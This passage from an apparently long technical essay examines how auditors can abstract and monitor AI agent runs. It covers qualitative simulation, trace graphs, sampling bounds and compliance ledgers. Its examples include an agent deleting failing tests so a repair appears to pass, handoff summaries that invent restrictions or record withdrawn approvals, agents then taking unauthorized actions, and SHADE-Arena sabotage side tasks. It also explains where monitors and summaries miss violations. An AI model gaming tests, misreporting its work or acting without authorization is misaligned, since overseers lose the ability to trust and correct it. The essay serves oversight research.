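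In planning, "sound" means something different. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) gives the example of an abstract action, "log in", that stands for entering a username and then a password. Under the definition the paper uses, an action that is possible at either level must also be possible at the other and have the same results. A plan that provably works at the abstract level therefore also works in detail, which QSIM's theorem does not guarantee. But the definition considers only detailed steps that carry out some abstract action. If an agent enters a username and then opens a file instead, the comparison excludes that behavior, so an abstraction can be sound for planning and still omit what an auditor is looking for.

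### Claims about every path

Shults and Kuipers wrote a program, TL, that checks statements about QSIM's graphs. The statements are written in CTL*, a formal language that combines "necessarily" (on every path) and "possibly" (on at least one path) with words about time such as "always", "eventually" and "before". TL can often stop before building the whole graph, because part of the graph may be enough to decide whether a statement is true.

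A statement is universal if it contains no "possibly" once every "not" has been moved inward as far as it will go. For example, "it is not possible that a test disappears" is universal, because it means that on every path, all the tests remain. Shults and Kuipers proved that if a universal statement is true of the graph, a corresponding statement is true of every real solution. The reason is simple. Let R be the set of real behaviors and G the set of paths in the graph. Soundness means that

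R ⊆ G

so whatever is true of everything in G is true of everything in R. A claim that some path has a property doesn't transfer, because that path may be one of those in G that are not in R.

In the software repair, if the agent can't change how many tests there are, the total is 300 in every state it can reach. The statement "necessarily, the total is always 300" is then true of the graph, and therefore of every run, as long as the model is right. If the agent may edit the tests, the statement is false of the graph. This doesn't prove that the agent can make tests disappear, because the path that leads there might be impossible for a reason the model omits. Shults and Kuipers can prove such "possibly" claims only in the special case where every path in the graph is real. With an agent, it is often easier to try the path in a test environment, where one successful attempt proves the claim.

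Rules about order are universal too. In CTL*, an auditor can write "necessarily, verification comes before any change to the account", and runs that never change the account also satisfy this rule. If the harness refuses changes until the customer is verified, no path in the graph breaks the rule. If the rule is only in the prompt, a sound graph has to include paths that break it, so the auditor has to check each log instead.

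Claims that something will eventually happen are much harder to prove. Suppose every action costs at least one cent and the harness enforces the 50-dollar cap, so the run must end after at most 5,000 actions. The qualitative graph has an arrow from "between 0 and 40 dollars" back to itself, and a path can follow that arrow forever, so the claim "necessarily, the run eventually ends" is false of the graph even though it is true of the agent.

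### When a run fits no path

Soundness also lets an auditor reject a model. If a graph is sound, every behavior of a system that fits the model is a path through the graph. So when a record fits no path, either the record is inaccurate or the system doesn't fit the model. Kuipers describes using this to monitor a working system by comparing a stream of observations with the predictions of several models.

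An auditor could compare the constructed run with two models, one in which the harness protects the tests and one in which the agent may edit them. The run fits both models up to step 210. At step 260, the total is below 300. No path in the first model allows this, so the auditor can reject that model. This doesn't prove the agent is to blame, since the test program may have miscounted. The run also doesn't confirm the second model, because many wrong models would fit it too.

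Adding numbers makes the comparison stricter. In Kuipers's method, a modeler can attach a range to an unknown value, and a behavior is refuted when two ranges for the same value don't overlap. Suppose each call costs between 10 cents and 2 dollars, the log records four calls between steps 210 and 260, and spending rises by 10 dollars over those steps. Four calls should cost between 40 cents and 8 dollars, so either the prices in the model are wrong or some of the spending is missing from the log.

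Trace graphs are less reliable at catching missing actions in a log than extra ones. Cho and colleagues took real sequences of actions, made one change to each, and checked whether their graphs still accepted them. On seven datasets, the graphs rejected at least 90 percent of the sequences with an extra action. When the researchers removed an action instead, the rejection rate ranged from 98 percent on a set of coding tasks to 61 percent on customer service for a telephone company. A log with a missing entry often looks normal because the actions on either side of the gap could have followed each other directly.

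### Accurate summaries and covered futures

"This summary of a finished run is accurate" and "no future run can do this" are separate claims, and they need different evidence.

| Requirement | Accurate summary of a finished run | Envisionment that covers future runs | Trace graph that covers future runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct readings and labels | Yes | No, until somebody compares a log with it | Yes |
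| A model that omits no action | No | Yes | No, but it needs enough runs |
| An unchanged agent | No | No, if the tools and permissions stay the same | Yes |

A summary of a finished run doesn't depend on any coverage theorem. If the test program counted 296 tests at step 260, "below 300" is correct, because the map only compares two numbers. A claim that something never happened during the run also requires a complete log and checkpoints close enough together to catch a brief change.

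An envisionment that leaves the agent free to take any permitted action stays valid when the developer replaces the language model, but a trace graph may not. Cho and colleagues built graphs from one model's customer-service runs and replayed other models' runs through them. On average, the graphs could follow 96.2 percent of the other models' actions on airline tasks, 97.2 percent on retail tasks and 99.0 percent on telephone tasks, compared with practically all of the original model's actions. The actions that didn't fit include moves the original model had never made, and a safety claim based on the old graph wouldn't cover them.

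### Errors by language models

The table depends on correct labels, but in practice a language model may supply them, and it may also write the abstraction itself. In *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related skill by giving models 22 short programs and asking for a range for each variable at each marked point. An established verification program checked whether each range was sound, meaning that it contained every value the variable could have at that point.

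With the better of two prompting methods, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced sound ranges at every point in 20 of the 22 programs, and GPT-4o did so in 13. Some mistakes made a range less precise but left it sound, as when Gemini turned a range containing only 0 into the range from 0 to 9. Other mistakes, such as applying steps in the wrong order, made the answer unsound. In a program with six nested loops, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was sound at 31 of 33 points, though two unsound points can be enough to invalidate a proof. With the other prompting method, it was sound at only 8.

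These models are old by now, and newer ones would probably make fewer such errors. Even so, it is sensible to have a language model propose an abstraction and an ordinary program check it. This works well when the thing being checked has exact rules, like a program or a permission system, but less well for a label such as "useful search result".

Banihashemi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to simplify formal planning models for a stated purpose, then checked the results with planning software and human experts. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more when it had to merge alternative actions, and the most when it had to merge sequences of actions. An abstraction map for an agent's run often has to merge long sequences.

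When a long run no longer fits in a model's working context, the harness may have the model write a handoff summary, delete most of the history and continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, November 2026) examined these summaries in a set of artificial office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger that recorded what the agent was allowed to do, and Chu compared the summaries with the ledger.

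| Model | Summaries | Invented restriction | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

The true rates may be higher, because the two AI readers that made the judgments read only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged. A human reader also found more errors than the AI readers did in a check of 60 items from an earlier set of runs. Both models tested are small, and frontier models may behave differently.

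In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary recorded the approval, with a condition about a maintenance window, but left out the withdrawal. The agent that continued from this summary renamed the folder in two of four attempts. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent did not rename the folder in any attempt.

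Across two sets of such tests, removing the false approvals reduced the number of runs with unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120, and agents that received the full history took no unauthorized actions. In a later set, the reduction was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. The evidence that invented restrictions change behavior is weaker, because the planned test found no significant effect.

If a qualitative summary took its permission variable from the agent's notes, errors like these would make it wrong from the start. The map should instead read the harness's record of approvals, where "withdrawn" can be a separate value. An auditor also needs the log from before each handoff, because the agent's summary is not an adequate substitute for the history it replaced.

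### How many runs are enough

Even with perfect logs and labels, a trace graph contains only the moves that somebody has recorded. Cho and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes to see them all. Suppose the agent's full graph has r moves, and each of them appears in a run with probability at least p. If the runs are independent, the chance that N runs all miss a particular move is at most

(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−Np)

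The chance of missing at least one of the r moves is at most r times as large. To keep it below some small number d, we need r·e^(−Np) ≤ d, which gives

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/d)

Their graph for the coding harness SWE-agent has 51 moves. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 51/0.05 is about 6.93, and dividing by p shows that 693 runs are enough. This number depends much more on how rare the moves are than on how many there are. Halving p doubles it, while doubling the number of moves to 102 adds only about 69 runs.

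The bound is therefore of little help with rare events. If an agent deletes tests in one run out of a thousand, 693 runs have about a 50 percent chance of containing no deletion. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one requires about 3,000 runs. It is also impossible to determine p from runs in which the move never occurred.

The runs must also be independent and come from the same source as future runs. Real runs are not fully independent, and Cho and colleagues estimate that this raises the number of runs needed by about 11 percent on average. A new model, a new tool or a new kind of task is a bigger problem, because the old runs then provide little evidence about which moves to expect.

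### The cost of deleting rare moves

The proof assumes that seeing a move once is enough to put it in the graph. But Cho and colleagues' method ends by deleting moves seen only once, so the bound applies to the graph before this deletion.

If each move appears at most once per run, it now has to appear in at least two runs to survive. The chance that it doesn't is

(1 − p)^N + Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

With 693 runs and p = 0.01, this is about 0.0076 for one move. Multiplying by 51 gives 0.39, so the upper bound on the chance of an incomplete graph rises from 5 percent to 39 percent. Getting it back to 5 percent takes about 920 runs.

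The larger problem for an auditor is that the method can delete rare but important moves. Suppose an agent deletes the failing tests in one of a hundred runs of the software repair. The arrow from q2, where some tests still fail, to q4, where the total number of tests has dropped, occurs only once, and the method deletes it because q2 has other ways out. The method never deletes nodes, so q4 stays in the graph with nothing leading to it. An attentive auditor might wonder why, but a program that searched for paths from the start to q4 would find none.

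The usual test of a graph's quality wouldn't reveal the loss. Cho and colleagues measure the share of a run's actions that the graph can replay, and on SWE-agent it is 99.9 percent even after the deletions. One missing arrow barely changes an average over thousands of actions.

Most rare moves are probably harmless, so it is reasonable to leave them out of the main graph. In the SWE-agent data, 16 of the 25 nodes appeared only in failed runs, and all 16 were unusual variants of tool output. An auditor could still keep rare moves in a separate list with links to the logs. The list would contain a lot of clutter, but it would also include the deleted tests.

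### Guarantees about probabilities

ProbGuard, the monitor that steps in when a run seems likely to become unsafe, needs to know how often moves occur as well as which ones exist. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use a type of guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let p be the true probability of staying safe and p̂ the estimate from the recorded runs. The guarantee is that

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

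where the outer probability is over which runs happened to be recorded. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth in at least 95 percent of such samples.

That margin is too wide for rare dangers. If the true probability of staying safe is 0.99, an estimate of 0.89 still satisfies the guarantee, so the monitor could report an 11 percent danger when the true figure is 1 percent. A narrower margin would require many more runs.

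Such guarantees already require many runs. For the driving simulator, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated that 185 to 1,016 runs would be enough for a guarantee about the one safety property they check. For the household agent, they considered a stronger guarantee covering many properties at once, which would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. Their own experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, too few for either guarantee.

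The stronger guarantee wasn't achievable for the driving simulator because the simulated car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9 percent of the time, so small errors in the remaining probabilities have large effects on the final estimate. A coding agent with a checkpoint after every step could have a similar problem, since most steps don't change its qualitative state.

ProbGuard also treats rare moves differently from the method of Cho and colleagues. For the household agent, it adds one imaginary observation to every move that an expert considers possible. Suppose an expert allows two moves out of a state, and all 18 recorded moves went to the safe one. The estimated probability of the unsafe move is then

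(0 + 1) / (18 + 2) = 0.05

so a danger that no run has yet shown still counts. This helps only if the expert has thought of the move and the states can express it. The PAC guarantee takes the choice of states as given, so no number of runs can make up for a missing statement.

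## Spurious behaviors: paths that could never happen

A sound graph includes every real path, but it may also contain spurious behaviors, which are paths that no system fitting the model could follow. Alongside his coverage theorem, Kuipers used the example of a block on a spring to show that QSIM sometimes predicts such paths.

### A spring without friction

Let X be the block's distance from its resting position, V its velocity and A its acceleration. V is the rate of change of X, and A is the rate of change of V. The spring pulls the block back, so A = −f(X), where all we know about f is that it increases and that f(0) = 0. For every such f, the block swings back and forth forever with the same peak speed, because its energy per unit of mass is constant:

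E = ½V² + P(X)

Here P is the energy stored in the spring, and its slope is f. The rate of change of E is V·A + f(X)·V, which is zero because A = −f(X).

Kuipers starts the simulation as the block passes through the middle at its top speed, V*. For almost a full cycle, QSIM finds only one possible next state each time. Then the block approaches the middle again, with X and A heading for zero together and V rising toward V*. The constraints don't determine which arrives first, so QSIM branches:

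- V reaches V* just as the block reaches the middle, and the motion repeats.
- The block reaches the middle first, so V peaks below V* and the swing has shrunk.
- V reaches V* first and keeps rising, so the swing has grown.

Only the first of these can happen. But QSIM branches the same way in every later cycle, so its graph also contains paths in which the swing shrinks, grows and shrinks again. A numerical simulation avoids this because the exact values of X and V fix the energy. The qualitative state "V between 0 and V*, rising" fits many different energies, and QSIM looks only one step ahead.

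In *An Assessment of Current Qualitative Simulation Techniques*, Fouché and Kuipers (1990) counted the behaviors QSIM produced when the spring started stretched and the block started at rest. By the eighth time-point after the start, there were 26. One filter plots pairs of variables, such as velocity and acceleration, against each other and removes any behavior whose curve crosses itself without closing into a loop, because the same state can't have two different futures. This filter left 7 behaviors.

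A second filter checks energy. The change in the block's kinetic energy must equal the work done by the spring plus the work done by friction, and the filter compares only the signs. If the block stops short of its starting point, its kinetic energy hasn't changed, because it was at rest before and is at rest now. But the spring is less stretched than it was, so it has done positive work, and there is no friction to cancel it. The filter rejects this behavior because zero can't equal a positive quantity. If the block overshoots its starting point, it is still moving as it passes that point, so it has gained kinetic energy although the spring has done no net work. The filter rejects this too, which leaves only the real behavior, in which the block returns exactly to its starting point.

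The energy filter requires the user to identify which variables represent the spring's force and which represent friction, and it still misses some spurious behaviors. When Fouché and Kuipers added friction and kept track of whether the acceleration was rising or falling, QSIM still produced 103 behaviors by the tenth time-point, many of them spurious. In one, the sum of two forces was larger than before, although one force was unchanged and the other had fallen. QSIM missed the contradiction because it had no landmark for the earlier sum. Adding landmarks to catch such cases would have made QSIM branch even more.

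### A cycle that has to end

The trace graph of the constructed run has the same weakness. Every complete path through it starts with q0, q1 and q2, makes n detours to q3 and back, and ends with q4 and q5, but the graph sets no limit on n.

The meanings of the states do limit it. In q2, between 0 and 12 tests fail and the number has just fallen. In q3 the number is unchanged, and it doesn't rise in any state in the cycle. The first visit to q2 therefore leaves at most 11 failing tests, and each later visit leaves at least one fewer. An eleventh visit leaves one, and a twelfth would leave none, which q2 doesn't allow. The run can therefore enter q2 at most 11 times, so n is at most 10.

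This leaves 11 complete paths that the labels permit, and infinitely many spurious ones. The recorded run is the path with n = 1. The path q0, q1, q2, q4, q5, with n = 0, was not recorded but is possible, because an agent could repair three tests and then delete the other nine before the next checkpoint. An auditor who removed every path that no run had followed would lose this quicker deletion along with the endless loops.

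Like energy in the spring example, the exact number of failing tests limits where the path can go, even though the qualitative state omits it. This limit depends on the graph having no state in which failures rise. A graph built from a hundred runs would probably have such a state, because agents often break one test while fixing another. A run could then go around the larger cycle more than 11 times, and the number of failing tests alone would no longer show that it must stop.

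### Why no program can remove them all

Kuipers's spring example refuted some early researchers' conjecture that every behavior their programs predicted was real, and others soon found more kinds of spurious behavior. But Yılmaz and Say point out that each discovery also provided a way to remove the behavior, because a proof that a behavior is impossible can be turned into a filter. It seemed that enough filters might eventually make a simulator both sound and complete.

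In 2003, Say and Akın proved that no qualitative simulator can be both sound and complete. Their proof uses Hilbert's Tenth Problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. Say and Akın showed how to turn an equation into a series of QSIM models that have a possible behavior only if the equation has a solution. A sound and complete simulator would therefore provide the method that Hilbert's problem asks for.

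A later construction by Yılmaz and Say shows how a model of continuous quantities can test for whole numbers. Let x be an unknown positive constant and s the time since the start. At s = π, the value of sin(x·s) is zero only if x is a whole number. QSIM can describe this wave through its derivatives. The model then includes the variable

F = sin²(x·s) / sin(s)

and requires F to stay finite until the simulation ends at s = π. The denominator is zero at that moment, so the numerator must be zero too, and x must be a whole number.

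If the model also includes the equation x² = 2, the only positive solution is about 1.414, which makes the numerator about 0.93 at the end. F then grows without limit, so the model has no possible behavior. With x² = 4 instead, x is 2 and F stays finite. These two equations are easy to solve, but the same construction works for every polynomial equation, and no general method can decide them all. To remain sound, a simulator has to keep every behavior it can't rule out, and some of those will be impossible.

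Yılmaz and Say also found the problem in simpler modeling languages. Even a language with only sums and constants has it if a model can switch from one set of constraints to another. Such a model can imitate any computer program, with one set of constraints for each instruction. Yılmaz and Say put a contradiction at the program's end, so the model is possible only if the program runs forever. Deciding this for every program is the halting problem, which no program can solve. Without switching, a language with sums, products, constants and derivatives has the same problem. The proofs also cover simulators that add numerical ranges.

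A more modest aim would be to remove every behavior that somebody can prove impossible. Taşdemir and Say showed in *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won't Go Away* that no single simulator can do this either, if it is sound, always starts its output within a finite time and never withdraws what it has printed. For any such simulator Q, they build a model that runs a copy of Q on the model itself. If Q rejects the model as impossible, the model ends normally, which means it was possible and Q was wrong to reject it. A sound simulator can't make that mistake, so Q must accept the model. But when Q accepts it, the model runs into a built-in contradiction, so Q has accepted something impossible. Another simulator can reject the model by following it to that contradiction.

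Gödel used the same kind of self-reference to show that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system. Taşdemir and Say also found models without self-reference in which the check is possible but takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

### What the proofs mean for an agent's graph

These theorems are about programs that must handle every model anyone could write. Taşdemir and Say acknowledge that no sensible user would submit models like theirs. Yılmaz and Say add that a better filter could remove most of the spurious behaviors that annoy users in practice.

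A small model of an agent's run is also much easier to check. Suppose the agent in the constructed run can delete tests but not add any, and the harness counts spending in whole cents up to the 50-dollar cap. The 45,451 possible pairs of failing and total tests and 5,001 possible amounts of spending make about 227 million combinations. A computer can check all of them to determine which states the agent could reach under the model's rules. The impossibility theorems don't prevent this, because the number of combinations is finite.

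That only settles questions about the three numbers. Whether an agent could really repair a particular test depends on the software, and an agent with a command line can write and run programs. A real computer has finite memory, so a search could find the answer in principle, but there are far too many states to search. The auditor has to use a simpler model and accept some spurious paths.

Discarding the exact amounts by which actions change variables creates spurious paths in a simulation, but it can also make an unanswerable question answerable. According to Bonet and Geffner's *Qualitative Numeric Planning*, no program can solve every planning problem with numerical variables. But if actions only raise or lower the variables by unspecified amounts, a program can always determine whether a plan exists.

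### Paths that merging adds

Trace graphs have another source of extra paths. When Cho and colleagues merge nodes that share a label, the merged graph can contain a path that joins the beginning of one run to the end of another.

Suppose that in one run, a customer-service agent verifies the customer, looks up the account and changes the address. In a second run, it looks up an account to answer a simple question and then replies. If the graph merges the two lookups into one node, it also contains a path in which the agent looks up an account and changes the address without verifying anybody. That path is spurious if the harness blocks unverified changes. If only the prompt forbids them, the path is a real danger that no run has shown yet, and merging the lookups has helped the auditor see it.

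A graph needs extra paths to replay most new runs. In most of the runs that Cho and colleagues set aside for testing, the actions occur in an order that never appears in the training runs. The graphs can still replay these runs, because a replay requires only that each action has followed the previous one somewhere in the training data.

The extra paths are still a tiny share of all possible sequences, so the graphs reject every random sequence and nearly all shuffled ones. A larger graph is not necessarily stricter. On WebArena, RPNI's graph was about 15 times as large as Cho and colleagues' graph, but it accepted 75.3 percent of the shuffled sequences.

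Random and shuffled sequences are easy to reject because nearly every step in them is wrong. Besides adding and removing single actions, Cho and colleagues tried three other changes on the same seven datasets:

| Change to a real sequence | Share rejected, lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|
| Swap two neighboring actions | 93% to 100% |
| Replace one action with another | 77% to 100% |
| Shuffle the last 30 percent | 68% to 100% |

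The 68 percent is for WebArena, and every other dataset had at least 97 percent on that test. These figures measure how selective the graphs are. They don't give the share of accepted paths that are spurious, because some altered sequences could be valid runs. For example, an agent that searched for a file could often have opened it instead.

### Ranges and rules

Numerical ranges can remove many spurious paths. *Qualitative and quantitative simulation* (Berleant and Kuipers, 1997) gives the example of a rocket fired straight up. A simulator can't determine from signs alone whether the rocket escapes Earth's gravity or falls back. The paper's program, Q3, attaches a range to each value in a behavior, then uses the constraints to narrow the ranges. Suppose X + Y = Z, with X between 2 and 5, Y between 4 and 6, and Z between 0 and 7. X and Y add up to at least 6, so Z is between 6 and 7. X can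 then be at most 3 and Y at most 5. If Z had to be below 6, no values would fit, and the program would delete the behavior.

Ranges are wide when the time-points are far apart, because a rate can change a lot between them. Q3 therefore inserts extra time-points and narrows the ranges again. Placing checkpoints closer together in an agent's log has a similar effect.

In the repair example, suppose every stretch between checkpoints costs at least 3 dollars. The run is in q1 at the first checkpoint after the start, and in the cycle it can enter q2 only at even-numbered checkpoints. By the fourteenth checkpoint, it has spent at least 42 dollars, but in q2 it must have spent less than 40. The run can therefore enter q2 at most six times, instead of 11.

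This conclusion depends on the 3-dollar minimum. No stretch of the recorded run cost less than that, but a later run might have a cheaper one. The filter would then delete a path that can happen, which would make a sound graph unsound. It is safer to take ranges from limits that the harness enforces.

The same caution applies to the temporal-logic rules about event order that a modeler can give to TeQSIM. If the harness enforces verification before any account change, adding that rule correctly removes the path on which the agent changes the address without verifying the customer. But if the rule is only an instruction to the agent, adding it removes the violations that the auditor wants to find.

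### Splitting a state that covers too much

Sometimes a path is spurious because one node covers two different situations. Kroening, Groce and Clarke describe a loop that program verification researchers use to handle this. The researchers build a simplified version of the program and check it against a specification. If the check finds a path that breaks the specification (a counterexample), they test whether the original program could follow it. If it couldn't, they refine the simplified version and check again.

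Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, describe a method in which a program analyzes each spurious counterexample to decide what to refine, while keeping the number of states small. Their experiments included a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches, which are circuits that each store one bit.

In the customer-service graph, the refinement adds only one node. It splits "look up" into one node for verified customers and another for everyone else, which removes the spurious path.

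Refining the repair graph adds more nodes. Removing the endless cycle in this way means splitting q2 and q3 by the exact number of failing tests, from 1 to 11. A graph that covers every possible number then needs 26 nodes instead of 6. Even the recorded run would have a separate node for each of its seven checkpoints, so the graph would no longer shorten the record.

The loop also depends on being able to test whether a counterexample is spurious. With a program, the test can use the code. But a hundred failed attempts to reproduce an agent's path in a test environment don't prove that the path is spurious, because the agent may have made other choices in those attempts.

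### Proving that a loop ends

An auditor who only needs to know that a run can't loop forever doesn't have to split anything. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues) studies plans whose actions raise or lower variables by unknown amounts. The variables are never negative, and each decrease has some minimum size unless it takes the variable to zero. So no variable can fall infinitely often without rising in between.

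The Sieve algorithm uses this fact to test whether a plan must end. It takes each group of states that can all reach one another and looks for an arrow that lowers a variable which no arrow in the group raises. A run can't use that arrow forever, so the algorithm deletes it. If no loops remain, every run must eventually leave the group. If loops remain, the algorithm repeats the test on the smaller groups that are left and reports a possible endless run when it finds a loop with no arrow it can delete.

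In one of their examples, the goal is to bring x from 10 down to 0, while y starts at 5. Action b lowers y. Action a lowers x and raises y, but is available only when y is zero. The plan is to repeat b until y is zero, do a once, and start over until x is zero. At first, the arrow for b has to stay, because a raises y. But nothing raises x, so the algorithm deletes the arrow for a. Now nothing raises y either, so it deletes the arrow for b. No loop is left, so the plan always finishes, although nobody can predict how many steps it will take.

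In the cycle between q2 and q3, the arrow back to q2 lowers the number of failing tests, and no arrow in the cycle raises it. Deleting that arrow breaks the cycle, so the looping must end. The limit of 11 visits comes from counting whole tests, not from the algorithm.

If the agent can also break tests, we can no longer use the number of failing tests to prove that a run ends, but we can use the money left. With an enforced spending cap and a minimum cost per action, the money left falls with each action and never rises, so the algorithm can delete every arrow. This proves that every run must end, however the agent chooses its actions, which the ordinary graph couldn't show.

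The test is also practical because its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of qualitative states, though that number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### What false alarms cost an auditor

According to de Jong, spurious predictions seriously compromised the use of qualitative simulation in science and engineering. The number of predictions makes the problem worse, because somebody has to check whether each predicted disaster can happen, and a long list may contain many that can't.

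An auditor can avoid much of this work by checking arrows instead of whole paths. Infinitely many paths in the repair graph lead to deleted tests, but all of them use the arrow from q2 to q4. If the agent has permission to delete tests, that arrow is a real danger, however many of the paths leading to it are spurious. The endless cycle matters only if the auditor asks whether the agent could work forever without finishing, which the auditor can check with a single termination test.

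False alarms about recorded runs are harder to avoid, because the auditor may have to check a different log for each one. Cho and colleagues tried a simple rule that flags a SWE-agent run when a measure of its looping passes a threshold. The rule caught 45.1 percent of the failing runs, and 95.6 percent of the runs it flagged had failed. They describe this as a near-zero rate of false alarms.

But 84.3 percent of all SWE-agent runs fail, so even flags placed at random would usually be right. If the test runs failed at that rate, then out of 1,000 runs the rule would flag about 380 of the 843 failures and about 17 of the 157 successes, or roughly 11 percent of the successes. If the rule flagged the same shares of failures and successes for an agent that failed in only 1 percent of runs, the auditor would have to open about 25 flagged logs to find each failure, and would still miss more than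 half of the failures.

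## What the summary loses

False alarms waste an auditor's time, but a summary can also hide a violation completely. This happens when a run that breaks a rule has the same summary as a run that follows it.

### Two runs with one summary

Here, the summary α(τ) of a whole run τ is its path through the qualitative states. If two runs τ₁ and τ₂ have the same summary, but a rule permits τ₁ and forbids τ₂, then any deterministic method of judging from the summary alone gives both runs the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Guessing doesn't help, because a reader who reports a violation with probability p is wrong about τ₁ with probability p and about τ₂ with probability 1 − p, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. A summary is therefore enough to apply a rule only if all runs that share a summary get the same verdict under that rule.

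The summary of the constructed repair run is enough to check some rules. It shows that the agent didn't keep all 300 tests and that it stayed under the 50-dollar cap. It isn't enough to check the rule "delete no test unless the user has agreed", because the map has no variable for the user's permission. The summary also doesn't identify the deleted tests, which could be any four of the 12 that failed at the start. That makes 495 possible sets, all with the same summary. The deleted tests might cover a feature that the user wanted to drop, or they might be the only tests of the payment system.

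The same problem affects amounts. Suppose the company decides after the run that no repair should have cost more than 45 dollars. A run that ended at 41 dollars complies and a run that ended at 49 doesn't, but the summary lists both as "between 40 and 50".

*When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein et al., 2026) constructs three runs of a simulated team to demonstrate this kind of loss. The agents start with repair work, then an authorized notice changes their goal to delivering supplies. In all three runs, agent A receives and acknowledges the notice. The runs differ only in the next time step, after which every agent waits until the end.

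| Next event | Success | Required tasks completed | Agents that acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A continues the cancelled repair | No | 0 | 1 |
| B, which never received the notice, continues the repair | No | 0 | 1 |
| An agent tries a forbidden shortcut, and the simulator blocks it | No | 0 | 1 |

A's repair work breaks a rule against ignoring a notice, while B has done nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues built these runs by hand, so the runs show that the loss is possible but not that it is common. In a larger set of simulations, one scripted controller tried forbidden shortcuts 1,533 times, and the simulator blocked every attempt. A summary of what changed in the simulated world would have shown none of these attempts.

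Adding counts of informed obsolete work, uninformed obsolete work and blocked attempts distinguishes the three runs, provided the harness records when each agent received the notice.

### Merging can't add information

Cho and colleagues state a more general version of the limit. Let A be the label of an action, C the group that the label belongs to after merging, and Y the outcome of the run. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how uncertain something is. Then

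H(Y | C) ≥ H(Y | A)

so knowing only the group leaves at least as much uncertainty about the outcome as knowing the label. The reason is that anyone who knows the label can work out the group. The two sides are equal only if every merged label has the same chance of each outcome as the others in its group.

For example, suppose half of an agent's edits repair code and half delete tests, and 10 percent of the repairs and 90 percent of the deletions come from runs that break a rule. If we know the kind of edit, the uncertainty about whether the run broke the rule is 0.47 bits. If the graph merges both kinds into "edit", half of all edits come from runs that broke the rule, and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. If 10 percent of each kind came from such runs, merging them would not change the uncertainty.

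Cho and colleagues use this idea to choose which labels to merge. Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for groups that minimize

I(C; A) − β·I(C; Y)

where I is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalizes detail, the second rewards groups that help predict the outcome, and β sets the balance between them. On eight labeled datasets, this grouping raised the AUROC for predicting failures by 0.044 on average, and by 0.143 on the safety benchmark ATBench.

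That improvement is possible even though merging can't add information. The inequality assumes that we know the exact probabilities, but a classifier has to estimate them, and it has more observations per category when there are fewer categories.

The method preserves information about only one chosen outcome, Y, which is the larger problem for an auditor. If Y is "no test fails at the end", then repairing the code and deleting the tests may predict Y equally well, in which case merging them loses no information about Y. Every rule an auditor might want to check has its own Y, and some of these rules don't exist yet when the summary is written.

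### A record written before the rules

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar et al., 2026) tests how well a short record works for rules that its writer has never seen. A language model, the writer, reads each trajectory once and produces a factual record called a ledger. Later, another copy of the model, the reader, receives the ledger and one policy, but not the trajectory, and rates its suspicion from 1 to 10. In the main experiments, both are Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small open model. The study concerns policy compliance and doesn't use qualitative states, but an auditor working from a stored summary would be in the same position as the reader.

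The study covers 900 trajectories. A third come from SHADE-Arena, a sabotage benchmark, and in half of these the agent also completed a hidden side task. The rest come from the customer-service benchmarks τ-bench and τ²-bench. Some policies forbid a single action, such as making a purchase, while others depend on several facts, such as a ban on emailing any address the user never mentioned. Scripts computed the correct verdicts from the tool logs.

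On the four SHADE-Arena policies that combine facts, the reader with the ledger had an average AUROC of 0.777, where guessing would score 0.5. The same model reading the whole trajectory scored 0.706, and a model with 31 billion parameters scored 0.713. Most of the gain came from the ban on unmentioned addresses, where the reader with the ledger scored 0.840, the same model reading the whole trajectory scored 0.591, and the larger model scored 0.630. Across eight sets of policies, the reader with the ledger did significantly better than the same model rereading the trajectory on four, and there was no detectable difference on the others. The larger model was still better at some tasks, including τ-bench policies that involve counting orders and adding up payments.

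A ledger can't contain more information about a run than the trajectory does, so the gain must come from how the model reads. A small model overlooks things in 30,000 tokens of text. When Nagarajan and colleagues made the model list the relevant actions before deciding, the ledger no longer had a significant advantage among answers that didn't hit the length limit.

The ledger also uses fewer tokens when there are several policies to check. Checking one policy against a SHADE-Arena trajectory takes about 30,000 tokens by rereading the trajectory and 34,000 with a ledger, including writing the ledger. Each further check takes another 30,000 tokens by rereading but only about 2,100 with the ledger. For eight policies, the totals are about 240,000 and 49,000. This assumes that the policies arrive one at a time. In a separate test with ten policies in a single prompt, rereading was about as accurate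 as the ledger and used about as many tokens.

### Prose, forms and extracted fields

The study compares several ways of writing the record. A narrative ledger describes every action in order, in prose. A structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions, a count of operations and the user's constraints. A script writes the third kind without a language model, listing each tool call with any addresses, amounts, file names and dates it finds. The table gives the AUROC for each, using the same 12B reader.

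| What the reader sees | SHADE-Arena, single action | SHADE-Arena, combined facts | τ-bench, single action | τ-bench, combined facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative ledger | 0.882 | 0.777 | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| Structured ledger | 0.865 | 0.705 | 0.925 | 0.846 |
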